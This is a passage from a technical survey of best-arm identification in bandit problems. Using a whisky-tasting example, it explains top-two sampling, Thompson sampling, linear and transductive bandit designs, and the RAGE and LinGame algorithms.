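At first every tail goes to B, and C gets nothing. The evidence against C still rises, because A's average is becoming more precise, but it rises slowly. After 150 sips the evidence against B catches up with the evidence against C. The shares for A, B and C are then 46.7, 46.7 and 6.7 per cent, almost exactly the ideal ones, though the host never computed them. From then on, each tail goes to whichever rival has less evidence against it. The host stops at 165 sips, ten fewer than with elimination.

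A real run would be noisier. If B's next mark were 8.1, its average would rise to 7.1, the evidence for A over B would fall from 0.63 to 0.42, and B would remain the challenger.

Russo's own versions are Bayesian. The learner begins with a prior distribution over the options' values and updates it after each answer. The resulting posterior distribution gives every option a probability of being the best. With a flat prior, ten sips of each bottle make these probabilities about 86 per cent for A, 13 for B and 1 for C. Russo proposed three ways to pick the pair:

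- Top-two probability sampling takes the two options most likely to be best.
- Top-two value sampling also asks by how much an option would win. It scores each option by its expected lead over the best of the others, counting zero whenever it is not the best. An option with a 5 per cent chance of winning by a full mark scores 0.05, and so ranks above one with a 20 per cent chance of winning by a tenth of a mark, which scores 0.02.
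- Top-two Thompson sampling draws a random list of values from the posterior and takes the best option on that list as leader. If the coin calls for a challenger, it keeps drawing lists until one has a different option on top.

Russo proved that the value score and the probability of being best shrink at the same exponential rate for every inferior option. In the long run, all three versions divide the queries the same way.

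### Why ordinary Thompson sampling certifies slowly

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, is a popular method for keeping cumulative regret low. It draws one set of option values from the posterior and queries the option with the highest value, so it queries each option with exactly the posterior probability that the option is best. This works well for a doctor who wants to treat patients effectively while learning, but badly for someone who mainly wants to be sure which option is best.

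Once an option has a 95 per cent probability of being best, Thompson sampling queries anything else only about once in 20 steps. By then the leader's average is already precise, and the remaining doubt comes from the rivals. At 1 per cent doubt, the rivals get only one query in a hundred, so each tenfold drop in doubt takes about ten times as long as the one before. Russo proved that under Thompson sampling the posterior probability of a wrong answer falls only as a power of the number of queries, whereas under top-two sampling it falls exponentially. This is a Bayesian form of the conflict that Bubeck and colleagues found between low regret and confident identification.

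The effect appears at ordinary confidence levels. Russo tested five options with yes-or-no outcomes and success rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Thompson sampling reached low levels of confidence as fast as its top-two version, but it needed over 60 per cent more queries to reach 95 per cent posterior confidence and over 250 per cent more to reach 99 per cent. Russo left out the comparison at 99.9 per cent because Thompson sampling would have taken too long.

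All three top-two versions needed fewer than half as many queries as equal sampling in this problem. They gave about half of their queries to the best option and most of the rest to the runner-up, and they ended with equal evidence against all four inferior options. Equal sampling ended with roughly ten times as much evidence against the option at 0.1 as against the one at 0.4.

The queries balance out because the posterior probability that a rival is best shrinks roughly like exp(−evidence), where the evidence is the quantity in the stopping rule. A rival that has had too many queries therefore becomes exponentially less likely to be the challenger than one that has had too few, and it gets almost no queries until the others catch up. Equal evidence against every rival defines the ideal shares, except for the share of the best option, which the coin determines.

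### Why a fair coin is never far off

When top-two sampling uses a coin of bias β, the best option ends up with a share β of the queries. Russo proved that the posterior error then shrinks as fast as under any other rule that gives the best option that share, so only β is left to choose.

The ideal β depends on the unknown values, but a fair coin (β = 1/2) always achieves at least half the best possible rate. Suppose the best option's ideal share of queries is β*, leaving 1 − β* for its rivals. A fair coin gives the best option half the queries, which is at least half of β*. The rivals get the other half, and dividing that in the ideal proportions gives each at least half of its ideal share. After N steps, every option therefore has at least as many queries as it would have after N/2 ideal steps, so the evidence is at least as strong. In general, Russo's bound on the slowdown is the larger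 of β*/β and (1 − β*)/(1 − β).

For the three whiskies, using a fair coin instead of the ideal shares raises the characteristic time only from 34.3 to 34.4. The increase is larger when many rivals are equally close to the best option. If all 99 rivals are 0.1 behind in the previous section's example of 100 options, the best option should get about 9 per cent of the queries, but a fair coin gives it 50 per cent. This raises the factor that multiplies log(1/δ) from 24,000 to 40,000, the same as with equal sampling.

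Russo's theorem is about how fast the posterior concentrates on the right answer. It does not bound the expected number of queries before a delta-correct procedure stops, although the same constant, one over the characteristic time, determines both. The theorem also assumes that no two options have equal values and that the prior covers only a bounded range, which rules out a Gaussian prior.

### Fourteen test problems

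Russo then compared top-two Thompson sampling with idealised competitors on fourteen problems, averaging over 400 runs each. Five problems used yes-or-no answers and nine used Gaussian noise, with between 5 and 15 options. In some the values rose in even steps, and in some they were random. In four or five, all the options except the best were tied, which Russo included because top-two sampling should do badly there. Each run ended when some option reached a set posterior probability of being the best.

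At 99 per cent confidence, a coin tuned to the true values saved at most 15 per cent of the queries a fair coin needed. The large savings came on problems with tied rivals, and tuning gave no improvement on most of the others. In theory, the fair coin's worst result among the fourteen problems was needing 1.34 times as many queries as the tuned coin, when one option at 0.5 competed against fourteen at 0.3.

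The more surprising comparison was with an oracle that was given the true values, computed the ideal shares from them, and followed those shares exactly. It needed at least 19 per cent more queries than fair-coin top-two sampling on all fourteen problems, and more than twice as many on its worst problem. A second oracle, which used a common approximation to the ideal shares, needed more than three times as many on its worst problem.

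Russo left the explanation open but offered two likely reasons. The ideal shares are optimal only in the limit of very high confidence, and the oracle sets its shares from the true values without adjusting to the answers. If the first few sips of a bottle happen to be terrible, the posterior already rates it poorly, and a rule that responds to the answers can stop sampling it. The oracle keeps pouring it as planned. The ideal shares are therefore a useful target for analysis, but a procedure that matches them early is not necessarily the quickest at the confidence levels people use. However, these runs stopped on posterior confidence, which depends on the prior, rather than on a delta-correct test.

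### Which leaders and challengers are good enough

As the learner grows confident, it must draw more lists before a different option comes out on top. When the leader has a 99.9 per cent probability of being best, finding a challenger takes about 1,000 draws on average. To find out which parts of the method matter, Jourdan and colleagues combined two ways of choosing the leader (the option with the highest average, or a Thompson draw) with three ways of choosing the challenger: repeated draws, the rival with the least evidence against it, or that same rule with a penalty equal to the logarithm of the number of queries the rival has already had.

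For all six combinations, the expected number of queries reaches the best value possible for the chosen β as δ goes to zero. The proof requires three properties. Every option must eventually receive at least about √(N/n) queries, so that all the averages become accurate. The leader must then be the true best option except with a vanishing probability. A rival whose share already exceeds its target must almost never become the challenger. The shares then settle at their targets, which together with the stopping rule gives the result. Earlier guarantees of this kind covered only Gaussian answers, but these also cover any distribution on a known, bounded scale, such as marks out of ten.

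The combination that needs the least computation pairs the option with the highest average, as leader, with the unpenalised challenger. In the experiments at δ = 1 per cent, a few of its runs were extremely long, although the theorem covers it as fully as the others. Bandyopadhyay, Juneja and Agrawal (2024), in *Optimal Top-Two Method for Best Arm Identification and Fluid Analysis*, explain how this happens with a closely related method. If the best option starts with unlucky answers and two inferior options have equal values, those two can take turns as leader and challenger forever. The logarithmic penalty prevents this because it keeps growing for those two until the neglected best option has the lower score. Drawing the leader at random also prevents it, since even an unpromising option is sometimes drawn.

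On 1,000 random problems with ten yes-or-no options, KL-LUCB needed about twice as many queries as top-two sampling with those safeguards, and equal sampling needed about three times as many. Jourdan and colleagues also used a crop simulator in which the options were planting dates and the answers were yields with irregular, many-peaked distributions. Over 100 runs, the safeguarded versions slightly beat an oracle that divided its queries in the ideal shares.

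The theorem requires that no two options have the same value. The proof uses this condition only to show that every option gets enough queries, and the safeguarded versions handled ties in simulation. Jourdan and Degenne removed the condition for a version whose leader is the option with the highest upper confidence bound (UCB), which is its average plus a bonus that is larger for options with fewer queries. They also replaced the coin flip with a count, so the algorithm queries the leader whenever it has been queried in no more than a fraction β of the steps in which it led.

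This gave the first top-two guarantee that holds at every error probability, not just in the limit as that probability goes to zero. Any regret-minimising procedure can serve as the leader, provided that with high probability it picks the best option on all but a vanishing fraction of the steps. Giving about half of the queries to a challenger removes the conflict between low regret and confident identification.

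The guarantee is numerically very loose, though. For the three whiskies, the formula gives more than 20 million sips, while the idealised run above took 165. The guarantee is still useful because it holds at every error level and shows which properties of the leader matter. In experiments on 5,000 random ten-option problems at δ = 10 per cent, the UCB version performed about as well as the other top-two methods and slightly better than Track-and-Stop.

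### Removing the coin

A coin with a fixed bias β can at best reach the optimum for that β. Russo suggested periodically re-estimating the ideal β, but found this too complicated for an otherwise simple algorithm. Two later rules adapt β with almost no computation.

The first, information-directed selection, comes from You and colleagues in 2023. For Gaussian answers it queries the leader with probability N_c/(N_l + N_c), where N_l and N_c count the past queries of the leader and the current challenger. To see why this works, let p be the long-run fraction of steps in which rival a is the challenger. Its share of the queries is then wₐ = p·w₁/(w₁ + wₐ), and in those steps the leader gains p·wₐ/(w₁ + wₐ), which equals wₐ²/w₁. Summing over the rivals gives w₁ = Σwₐ²/w₁, or w₁² = Σwₐ², which is the identity that fixes the best option's share in the ideal allocation. As *Gap Entropy and Almost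 Instance-Wise Optimal Best-Arm Identification* (2026) recounts, You and colleagues proved the rule asymptotically optimal for Gaussian answers.

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues use the identity directly, like a thermostat. With Gaussian answers their anchor function is

g = Σ(Nₐ/N₁)² − 1

where N₁ is the leader's count and the sum runs over the rivals. If g is positive the leader has too few queries and gets the next one. Otherwise the challenger gets it. In the whisky example, ten sips each give g = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the host pours A. This continues until A has 15 sips, when g = 200/225 − 1 is negative and the host turns to B. For other kinds of answers a ratio of divergences replaces the squared ratio of counts.

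They proved that this method reaches the characteristic time as δ goes to zero, with no coin to tune, for Gaussian, yes-or-no and similar answers. They did so by studying an idealised version in which queries flow continuously. The weakest evidence against any rival rises until it matches the next weakest, and the two then rise together until all the rivals have joined. The table of sips showed this pattern. The shares become ideal only when the most over-queried option has been diluted to its proper share. In the example, C's ten early sips did not fall to its proper share of 6.7 per cent until there were 150 sips in total, so the shares could not come right sooner.

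In simulations with four Gaussian options, the anchored rule needed fewer queries than rules that used coins with various fixed biases. The proof relies on forced exploration. Without it, the plain version of the anchored rule got stuck on problems with tied rivals, while a version with the logarithmic penalty did not.

### Work since 2025

Recent papers mostly build on the fair-coin version with a penalised challenger. *Sharp Non-Asymptotic Analysis of the Penalized Challenger in β-EB-TCI for Bernoulli Bandits* (2026) analyses this version at fixed error levels for yes-or-no answers, with the exact logarithmic penalty that practitioners use. Jourdan and colleagues had called the lack of such guarantees the most pressing gap in the theory.

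*Optimal Best Arm Identification under Differential Privacy* (2025) adapts the same rule to a setting where the procedure must hide each individual's answer, which matters when the queries are questions to people. The adapted rule uses less than 8 times as many queries as the lower bound, however strict the privacy requirement is. Earlier work on the private problem had left a larger gap between the upper and lower bounds.

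The results are different when the budget is fixed. *Rate-optimal Design for Anytime Best Arm Identification* (2025) tested two top-two rules on budgets of increasing size and found that their error probability fell more slowly than exponentially. The error probability of Successive Rejects and two other methods designed for fixed budgets kept falling exponentially until it was below one in 10,000. The likely reason is that at such low error rates most of the remaining mistakes come from runs in which the best option started badly, and top-two rules seldom go back to an option that seems ruled out. This result describes the trend as budgets grow, so it does not show which method is better for a host with only forty sips.

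## Which queries help when options share features and cannot all be tried directly?

The methods described so far treat the options as unrelated, so a sip of one whisky gives no information about any other. The number of queries needed then grows with the number of options, and the host can learn nothing about a bottle that is too expensive to open. But options often share features, and a guest who likes one smoky whisky will probably like the next. Soare, Lazaric and Munos (2014), in *Best-Arm Identification in Linear Bandits*, worked out what to query in that case, and the most useful query can be an option that nobody would choose.

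### Learning weights instead of values

The linear model describes each option by d numbers, its features, and assumes that the option's value is a weighted sum of them:

value of z = z·θ = z₁θ₁ + z₂θ₂ + … + z_dθ_d

The reward vector θ (theta) holds the feature weights, which are unknown but the same for every option. A query with features x returns x·θ plus noise. With a thousand whiskies and five features, the host needs to learn five numbers instead of a thousand.

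Suppose the host describes each whisky by its smokiness and sweetness, and the guest scores each one above or below a neutral zero. The guest's weights are 3 for smokiness and 1 for sweetness, but the host doesn't know this. Two expensive bottles, P and Q, both have smokiness 1. P has sweetness 0.2 and Q has 0.1, so their values are 3.2 and 3.1, a gap of 0.1. The host also has two cheap whiskies, one with smokiness 1 and no sweetness, the other with sweetness 1 and no smokiness.

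The usual way to estimate θ is least squares, which picks the weights that make the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual answers as small as possible. The precision of the estimate depends on the direction in which one looks. Let wₓ be the share of the queries that goes to x, and let A(w) be the matrix Σ wₓ·x·xᵀ, which records how the querying is spread over the features. For any direction y, the least-squares estimate of y·θ after N queries has variance

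σ²·v(y)/N, where v(y) = yᵀA(w)⁻¹y

and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, which is 1 from here on. If each query concerns a single feature, v(y) is just y₁²/w₁ + y₂²/w₂ + …, so the features on which y has large entries need the most queries. If y depends on something that no query measures, v(y) is infinite, and as Kim (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Best Arm Identification for Semiparametric Bandits*, notes, no allocation of queries can then settle the choice.

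To choose between P and Q, the host only needs the sign of y·θ, where y = P − Q = (0, 0.1), because smokiness cancels out. If the host splits the sips evenly between P and Q, v(y) is 4. If the host pours only the cheap sweet whisky, v(y) is 0.1² = 0.01. Marks for that whisky measure the weight of sweetness directly, and the difference between P and Q is a tenth of that weight, so only a tenth of the noise carries over. At a δ of 5 per cent, the earlier lower bound requires the gap to be about 2.3 standard errors, which takes about 2,100 sips of P and Q or about 5 sips of the cheap sweet whisky.

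This saving depends entirely on the model, in which a unit of sweetness adds the same amount to the guest's enjoyment of any whisky, smoky or sweet. If the guest enjoys a touch of sweetness with smoke but dislikes sweet whisky, the five sips will lead the host to choose the wrong bottle, and more of the same sips will only make the host more confident in that choice. Tasting P and Q directly is slower but doesn't have this problem.

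### Three things a design can aim for

A design, or allocation, can aim for precision in different directions. G-optimal design, long used in statistics, makes the largest v(z) over all the options as small as possible, so that even the worst-estimated value is fairly precise. When the options are also the queries, the average of v(x), weighted by the shares, is always d, so the largest can't be below d. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that the best design reaches d.

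G-optimal design is suited to predicting every option's value, which is more than a choice requires. For the two expensive bottles, it assigns five-sixths of the sips to the cheap smoky whisky, because smokiness accounts for most of the uncertainty about either bottle's value. The sweet whisky gets only a sixth, so the host needs about 32 sips to choose instead of 5.

XY design, introduced by Soare and colleagues, makes v small for the differences between options instead. It gives all the sips to the sweet whisky. The variance of a difference is at most four times that of the worse-estimated of its two options, so G-optimal design also limits the variance of differences, but Soare and colleagues note that XY design can be arbitrarily better. Their bounds don't show this advantage, since the number of queries they prove sufficient is twice as large for XY design as for G-optimal design. Both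 numbers scale with d divided by the square of the smallest gap.

XY design still works too hard on some differences. It includes those between two poor options, which don't affect the choice, and it estimates a difference with a large gap as precisely as one with a tiny gap. The ideal is to consider only the differences that involve the best option z*, and to weight each of them by its gap:

ψ* = min over w, max over z ≠ z*, of v(z* − z) / Δ_z²

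Here Δ_z is the gap of option z. Soare and colleagues call the resulting allocation an oracle, because computing it requires the answer.

| Design | What it makes as small as possible | What the learner must know |
|---|---|---|
| G-optimal | the largest v(z) over all options | the features |
| XY | the largest v(z − z′) over all pairs of options | the features |
| Gap-weighted (oracle) | the largest v(z* − z)/Δ_z² over all rivals | the best option and every gap |

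### A poor option that settles the choice

Soare and colleagues built a test problem on which the three designs perform very differently, and most later papers have reused it. It has d + 1 options. The first d are the basis vectors e₁ to e_d, each with one feature equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. The last option, x′, has the features (cos 0.01, sin 0.01, 0, …, 0), so the angle between it and e₁ is 0.01 radians, or about half a degree. The reward vector is θ = 2e₁, which gives e₁ a value of 2, x′ a value of about 1.9999, and every other option a value of 0. The gap between e₁, the best option, and x′ is therefore about 0.0001, while the gap between e₁ and each of the others is 2.

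A procedure designed for unrelated options would soon drop e₂ through e_d and spend almost all its queries on e₁ and x′. With half the queries on each, v is 4, and v divided by the squared gap is 400 million.

The learner can use the features to compare x′ and e₁ with far fewer queries. Compared with e₁, x′ has a little more of the second feature and slightly less of the first, so it beats e₁ only if the second weight, θ₂, exceeds about 0.01. The true value of θ₂ is 0. The learner therefore needs to tell whether θ₂ is above or below 0.01. Querying e₂ is by far the best way to do this because it measures θ₂ directly, even though e₂ is one of the worst options.

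The arithmetic goes as follows. The difference direction e₁ − x′ is about (0.00005, −0.01), so

v = 0.00005²/w₁ + 0.01²/w₂

This is smallest when the shares are in proportion to 0.00005 and 0.01, or 0.5 per cent for e₁ and 99.5 per cent for e₂. Then v is 0.000101, and dividing it by the squared gap of 0.00000001 gives ψ* ≈ 10,100. The other basis vectors are so far behind the best option that about one query in 40,000 for each is enough to rule them out, so adding more features hardly changes the total.

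With equal shares, e₂ gets only one query in d + 1, and the figure becomes about 10,000 × (d + 1). For ten features it is 110,000, eleven times the ideal. G-optimal and XY design do little better because both spread the queries almost evenly over the d basis vectors. Neither can account for one difference being 20,000 times smaller than the rest, since the sizes of the differences depend on the unknown θ.

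Soare and colleagues tested this problem with 2 to 10 features at a δ of 5 per cent, averaging over 100 runs. The two static designs needed more queries as the number of features grew, while the oracle's number hardly changed. Soare and colleagues' adaptive method, which recomputes an XY design in phases over the options not yet ruled out, came close to the oracle's number.

The example is deliberately extreme, since few people would care about a difference of 0.0001 between options worth 2. Someone who accepts an ε-best option with ε = 0.001 could stop long before telling the two apart. But the same problem arises on a smaller scale whenever two good options are nearly alike, as P and Q are.

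### When the queries and the options are different sets

In the test problem, the learner could query any option, but the host could not pour P or Q because they were too expensive. Fiez, Jain and colleagues (2019) named this more general case the transductive linear bandit in *Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits*. The learner has a set X of possible queries and a set Z of options, both described by the same features, and has to find the best option in Z using noisy answers about x·θ for queries x in X. In machine learning, "transductive" describes inference from particular cases directly to other particular cases.

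Fiez and colleagues give an example of each way in which the two sets can be related:

- In a bar with hundreds of whiskies, the bartender offers tastes of the affordable ones before recommending an expensive one. The queries are a subset of the options.
- In drug discovery, a laboratory can test compounds and doses that would be unsafe for patients. The options, which are the approved treatments, are then a subset of the queries, and the unsafe ones may be the more informative.
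- Someone looking for a house chooses among whole houses, but answers questions about single attributes, such as the distance to work or the quality of the schools. No query is an option.

When each house either has or lacks each attribute, the third case is a combinatorial bandit, in which an option is a set of items and its value is the sum of the items' values. Fiez and colleagues assume throughout that the queries together cover all the features. This assumption fails if, for example, no affordable whisky is sweet, because tasting the affordable ones can't show whether the guest would like an expensive sweet one.

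### The lower bound with features

The lower-bound argument is the same as for unrelated options, except that the opponent must now change the weights instead of the values. For a rival z, let y = z* − z be the difference direction, so that z's gap is y·θ. An alternative reward vector θ′ makes z at least as good as z* if y·θ′ ≤ 0. A query x gives evidence against θ′ at an average rate of (x·θ − x·θ′)²/2, the same Gaussian divergence as before.

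For given shares w, the opponent looks for the θ′ that overturns the choice while producing the least evidence. The cheapest way is to change mainly the weights that the queries measure poorly, just far enough to close the gap. The evidence per query is then Δ_z²/(2v(y)). In the test problem with the ideal shares, the hardest alternative to rule out is about (1.99, 0.01, 0, …, 0), which makes e₁ and x′ exactly equal. As before, the best choice of shares then gives

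expected number of queries ≥ 2ψ* · kl(δ, 1 − δ)

so the characteristic time is T* = 2ψ*. For the test problem at a δ of 5 per cent, the bound is 2 × 10,100 × 2.65, or about 53,500 queries.

The bound that Fiez and colleagues state lacks the factor of 2. A case with two unrelated options shows that the factor is needed for a tight bound. If the basis vectors e₁ and e₂ represent the options and each option gets half of the queries, then v(e₁ − e₂) = 1/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 4, so ψ* is 4/Δ² and T* is 8/Δ². The earlier formula for unrelated options also gives 8/Δ², because the evidence per query is ¼ × Δ²/2 = Δ²/8. The factor is missing because the proof by Fiez and colleagues uses the squared difference between the two means as the divergence, without the ½. Their bound is still true, but only half as large as it could be. *Optimal Best-arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (Jedra and Proutiere, 2020)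 includes the factor.

Human answers can depart from the model in ways that change which queries work. Some people give higher ratings than others overall, as in the joke-rating data set Kim gives as an example, and the same person may be more generous on one day than another. Kim studies answers that contain an arbitrary shift on top of x·θ and the noise, so that only differences between queries are informative. Kim proved that the same lower bound holds, up to a constant factor, once the features of every query are measured relative to a reference query. Kim's algorithm picks queries at random in fixed shares and subtracts the average features, so the shift cancels out on average. The algorithm matches the bound up to logarithms and an additive term.

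For the whisky host, such a shift means the sweet whisky alone can't show whether the guest likes sweetness, because a high mark could also reflect a generous mood. Adding the smoky whisky doesn't help, since comparing the two shows only whether the guest prefers sweetness to smoke. The host needs a third, neutral whisky with neither feature to compare with the sweet one. Even if the shift stays constant, this takes about four times as many sips as before.

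### RAGE, round by round

The ideal shares depend on θ, so an algorithm has to approach them in stages. Fiez and colleagues proposed Randomized Adaptive Gap Elimination, or RAGE, which extends elimination to options with features. It starts with all n options. In round t, the learner

1. computes the XY design for the differences between the remaining options, and notes ρ, the largest v among those differences;
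2. sets the number of queries for the round to 8 × 1.2 × 4^(t+1) × ρ × log(n²t²/δ), where the 1.2 allows for a loss of up to 20 per cent in the next step;
3. rounds the shares to whole numbers of queries;
4. asks those queries and computes a new least-squares estimate from this round's answers alone;
5. drops every option that trails some other option by at least 2^−(t+2) according to the estimate.

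The formula in step 2 makes every estimated difference accurate to within a margin of 2^−(t+2), with probability at least 1 − δ/t². The learner then keeps the best option, because no rival can appear to lead it by more than this margin. It drops any option whose true gap is more than twice the margin, because that option will appear to trail the best one by more than the margin. Each round halves the margin, which quadruples the number of queries needed for a given design.

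The error allowances δ/t² add up to about 1.6δ over all the rounds, which is more than the δ that Fiez and colleagues promise. *An Empirical Process Approach to the Union Bound* (Katz-Samuels, Jain and colleagues, 2020) presents a later algorithm that halves the allowances. This brings the total below δ and barely increases the number of queries.

The learner discards the answers from earlier rounds so that it can use narrower error margins. Within a round, it fixes all the queries before any answer arrives, so the simple variance formula gives valid margins. If each query depended on the previous answers, the standard margins would be wider by a factor of about √d. Soare and colleagues tested a version of their method that updates after every answer and uses these wider margins, and it did no better than the static designs.

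Rounding matters because a share such as 0.5 per cent rarely gives a whole number of queries. Rounding down may leave out a query that the design needs, and rounding every share up may add many queries if the design uses many different ones. The procedure that Fiez and colleagues used in their experiments reduces the shares slightly and rounds them up, then adds or removes single queries until the total is right. To keep the loss from rounding within 20 per cent, it needs at least 280 queries when there are ten features. With the ideal shares for the test problem, it would divide 280 queries into 2 of e₁ and 278 of e₂.

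In the test problem with ten features, all eleven options remain in round 1, so the learner divides its queries equally among the ten basis vectors. The formula sets this round at about 24,000 queries, after which the learner drops e₂ to e₁₀ as options. From round 2, the only difference left is e₁ − x′, and 99.5 per cent of the queries go to e₂, which is no longer a candidate. Because ρ falls from 20 to 0.0001, rounds 2 to 6 need only the minimum of 280 queries each. The number then quadruples each round until the margin is small enough to separate the last two options, usually in round 12.

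By then, the learner has asked about 1.1 million queries, around 20 times the lower bound. Most of that difference comes from the cautious constants and from guarding against errors in every pair and every round. If the learner divided its queries equally in every round, the same formula would give about 12 million.

### What RAGE guarantees

Fiez and colleagues proved that RAGE needs at most on the order of

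ψ* · log(1/Δ_min) · log(n²·log²(1/Δ_min)/δ)

queries, where Δ_min is the smallest gap, plus the minimum for rounding in each round. The proof compares each round with the ideal design. The options left in round t have gaps of at most 2^−t, so the ideal design must already estimate their differences from the best option precisely enough for such gaps. Any difference between two remaining options is the difference between two of those, so its variance is at most four times as large. Each round therefore costs at most a constant times ψ*, apart from the logarithm of n²t²/δ, and there are about log₂(1/Δ_min) rounds.

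In the test problem, the last round accounts for about three-quarters of the queries, so the number of rounds barely matters there. Fiez and colleagues suspect that the factor log(1/Δ_min) is unnecessary in general. The factor that depends on the number of options can be a bigger problem. Katz-Samuels and colleagues point out that the number of options can be exponential in d in combinatorial problems, and they reduce this factor by using the correlation between the errors of similar options. In *On the Power of Adaptivity for ε-Best Arm Identification in Linear Bandits*, Maiti, Xu and Jamieson (2026) describe RAGE as near-optimal in the part of the bound that grows with log(1/δ), but say the part that doesn't may require many queries.

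### Four experiments

Fiez and colleagues compared RAGE with other methods on four problems, with δ set to 5 per cent and 20 runs each. No method returned a wrong option in any run.

On the first problem, which came from Soare and colleagues, RAGE performed about as well as the oracle and the best existing methods, while the static XY design needed many more queries. Soare and colleagues' adaptive method, which resembles RAGE but has a weaker guarantee, did almost as well.

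In the second problem, the number of options grew while the number of features stayed at two. θ was e₁, which was also the best option. Nearly all the others pointed in roughly the same direction, about 45 degrees away from e₁, with gaps of about 0.3. One more option pointed 135 degrees away and was by far the worst, but RAGE concentrated on it because querying it gave the most information about all the near-duplicates. LinGapE queries whatever best separates the leader from its closest challenger, but it first has to query every option once, so its total number of queries grew in proportion to the number of options.

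The third problem used options drawn at random from a sphere in five dimensions, with θ almost equal to one of the two closest options. RAGE needed far fewer queries than ALBA, an elimination method that uses a G-optimal design in each round. Fiez and colleagues attribute this gap to ALBA's design, which is meant to estimate the values of the remaining options precisely rather than the differences between them.

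Only the fourth problem had different sets of queries and options. The queries were the basis vectors. Half of the options were the first d/2 basis vectors, and the other half were copies of these, each turned by 0.1 radians towards one of the remaining basis vectors. θ was again e₁, so the main rival to e₁ was its turned copy, and the query that separated them was a basis vector that wasn't an option. RAGE needed significantly fewer queries than the static XY design. The earlier methods didn't cover this case, so there was no other comparison.

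Jedra and Proutiere later ran the second problem with thousands of options, comparing RAGE with Lazy Track-and-Stop, their extension of Track-and-Stop to options with features. Lazy Track-and-Stop follows the ideal shares for the current estimate of θ, but can recompute them as rarely as one likes, for instance only each time the number of queries doubles. Its stopping threshold depends on the number of features, not the number of options. The table gives the average number of queries at a δ of 5 per cent.

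| Options | RAGE | Lazy Track-and-Stop | Lazy Track-and-Stop, lower threshold | Oracle shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,148 | 1,409 | 425 | 476 |
| 2,500 | 1,441 | 1,404 | 458 | 492 |
| 5,000 | 1,540 | 1,401 | 435 | 516 |
| 7,500 | 1,598 | 1,434 | 448 | 548 |

Lazy Track-and-Stop with its first threshold did better than RAGE only when there were many options. Lowering the threshold, in a way that the proof of correctness still allows, cut its queries by more than two-thirds. The algorithm then beat even the oracle, which divided its queries in the ideal shares but used a stopping rule that became stricter as the number of options grew. As with unrelated options, deciding when to stop mattered about as much as deciding what to ask. The variant that tracks only the latest computed shares spread its tracked queries over an average of about two options out of thousands.

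A threshold that depends on the number of features has a drawback too, because it protects against errors in every direction, including errors that can't change the choice. It suits a problem with thousands of options and two features better than one with a handful of options and many features.

### Treating the lower bound as a game

In *Gamification of Pure Exploration for Linear Bandits*, Degenne, Ménard and colleagues (2020) turned the game between learner and opponent that defines T* into an algorithm, LinGame. The learner and opponent each make one move per query, and their moves gradually approach the solution, so LinGame, unlike Track-and-Stop, does not need to solve the whole problem after every answer.

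At each step, the algorithm

1. estimates θ and takes the option that looks best as its provisional answer;
2. gets a list of shares from AdaHedge, a standard procedure that gives more weight to choices that have paid off well so far;
3. finds the opponent's best reply, which is the alternative reward vector that overturns the provisional answer and is hardest to rule out with those shares;
4. credits each possible query with the evidence that it would supply against this alternative, using an optimistic estimate because θ is uncertain;
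5. asks the query whose count is furthest behind the total of its shares so far.

In the test problem, the opponent keeps proposing reward vectors whose second weight is just large enough to make x′ the best option. Querying e₂ gives the most evidence against these vectors, so e₂'s credit grows and AdaHedge raises its share. If e₂ already had a very large share, the opponent would change the first weight instead, raising e₁'s credit. AdaHedge's regret, the credit it loses compared with the best fixed shares, grows only like the square root of the number of steps, so the average loss per step goes to zero and the overall shares approach the ideal ones.

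The algorithm stops with the generalized likelihood ratio test described earlier, adapted to features. Degenne and colleagues proved that the expected number of queries divided by log(1/δ) approaches T* itself as δ goes to zero. Their proof assumes that the learner knows an upper bound on the length of θ, and they left open whether this is necessary. Jedra and Proutiere don't need this bound, but they state their guarantee only up to a constant factor. An earlier method by Karnin (2016) also reaches the lower bound in the limit, but Fiez and colleagues considered it impractical because it explores with a plain G-optimal design.

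Degenne and colleagues ran a version of the test problem with two features, an angle of 0.1 radians, θ = e₁ and a δ of 1 per cent. The table shows the average number of queries to each option over 100 runs. LinGame-C is a variant that doesn't need a provisional answer, because it assigns shares to pairs of queries and possible answers. The last column is for an earlier game-based method that doesn't make the same use of the features.

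| Query | LinGame | LinGame-C | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| e₁, the best option | 1,912 | 1,959 | 1,943 |
| e₂, the poor option | 5,119 | 4,818 | 4,987 |
| x′, the close rival | 104 | 77 | 1,775 |
| Total | 7,135 | 6,854 | 8,705 |

The earlier method used a fifth of its queries on the close rival, although querying it contributes almost nothing here. Both new versions needed about 1.7 to 1.8 times the lower bound for this problem, which is about 4,000 queries. They gave 70 to 72 per cent of their queries to e₂, whereas the ideal share is 95 per cent.

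Part of the excess comes from the stopping rule. Degenne and colleagues found actual error rates orders of magnitude below δ, and identified the stopping rule as the part of such algorithms most in need of improvement. LinGapE, which had not been proved to reach the lower bound, did slightly better than both versions on a test problem with a wider angle. On random options, only LinGame-C was competitive with LinGapE.

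All of these methods must go through the list of options, either to eliminate them one by one or to find the opponent's best reply. This becomes impractical when the options are, for example, all the possible routes through a city. *Optimal Exploration is no harder than Thompson Sampling* (2023) removes that step for the transductive problem. Its algorithm only needs to draw reward vectors from a posterior and find the best option for each one, which is the same work as ordinary Thompson sampling. For routes, a shortest-path program can do this without listing them. The probability of a wrong answer falls exponentially, at the best rate that any allocation can achieve in the limit. In experiments, the algorithm performed as well as existing asymptotically optimal methods.

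## How much does adapting to the answers save, and where do the known bounds still disagree?

Unlike a naive design, RAGE and the other adaptive methods aim their queries at the decision and change them as answers arrive. A static design can also aim its queries at the decision. For example, the plan to pour only the sweet whisky when choosing between the expensive bottles P and Q follows from the features alone, so the host can make it before the guest has tasted anything.

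With 100 unrelated options and one close rival to the best, dividing queries in the ideal proportions takes 25 times fewer queries than dividing them equally, but the learner can find out which rival is close only from the answers. When δ is small, that knowledge is all that adapting provides. The lower bound is the number of queries needed by a static allocation chosen with knowledge of the reward vector θ, so an adaptive learner can at best match that allocation. At ordinary error rates, however, it can do slightly better, as Russo's comparison with an oracle showed.

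### When a static plan costs d times as much

Fiez and colleagues proved that a learner who must fix the allocation without knowing θ can need on the order of d times as many queries, where d is the number of features. Their example has d options in d/2 pairs. The two options in a pair differ by a small angle, and different pairs share no features. Only one pair matters, and the learner does not know in advance which one.

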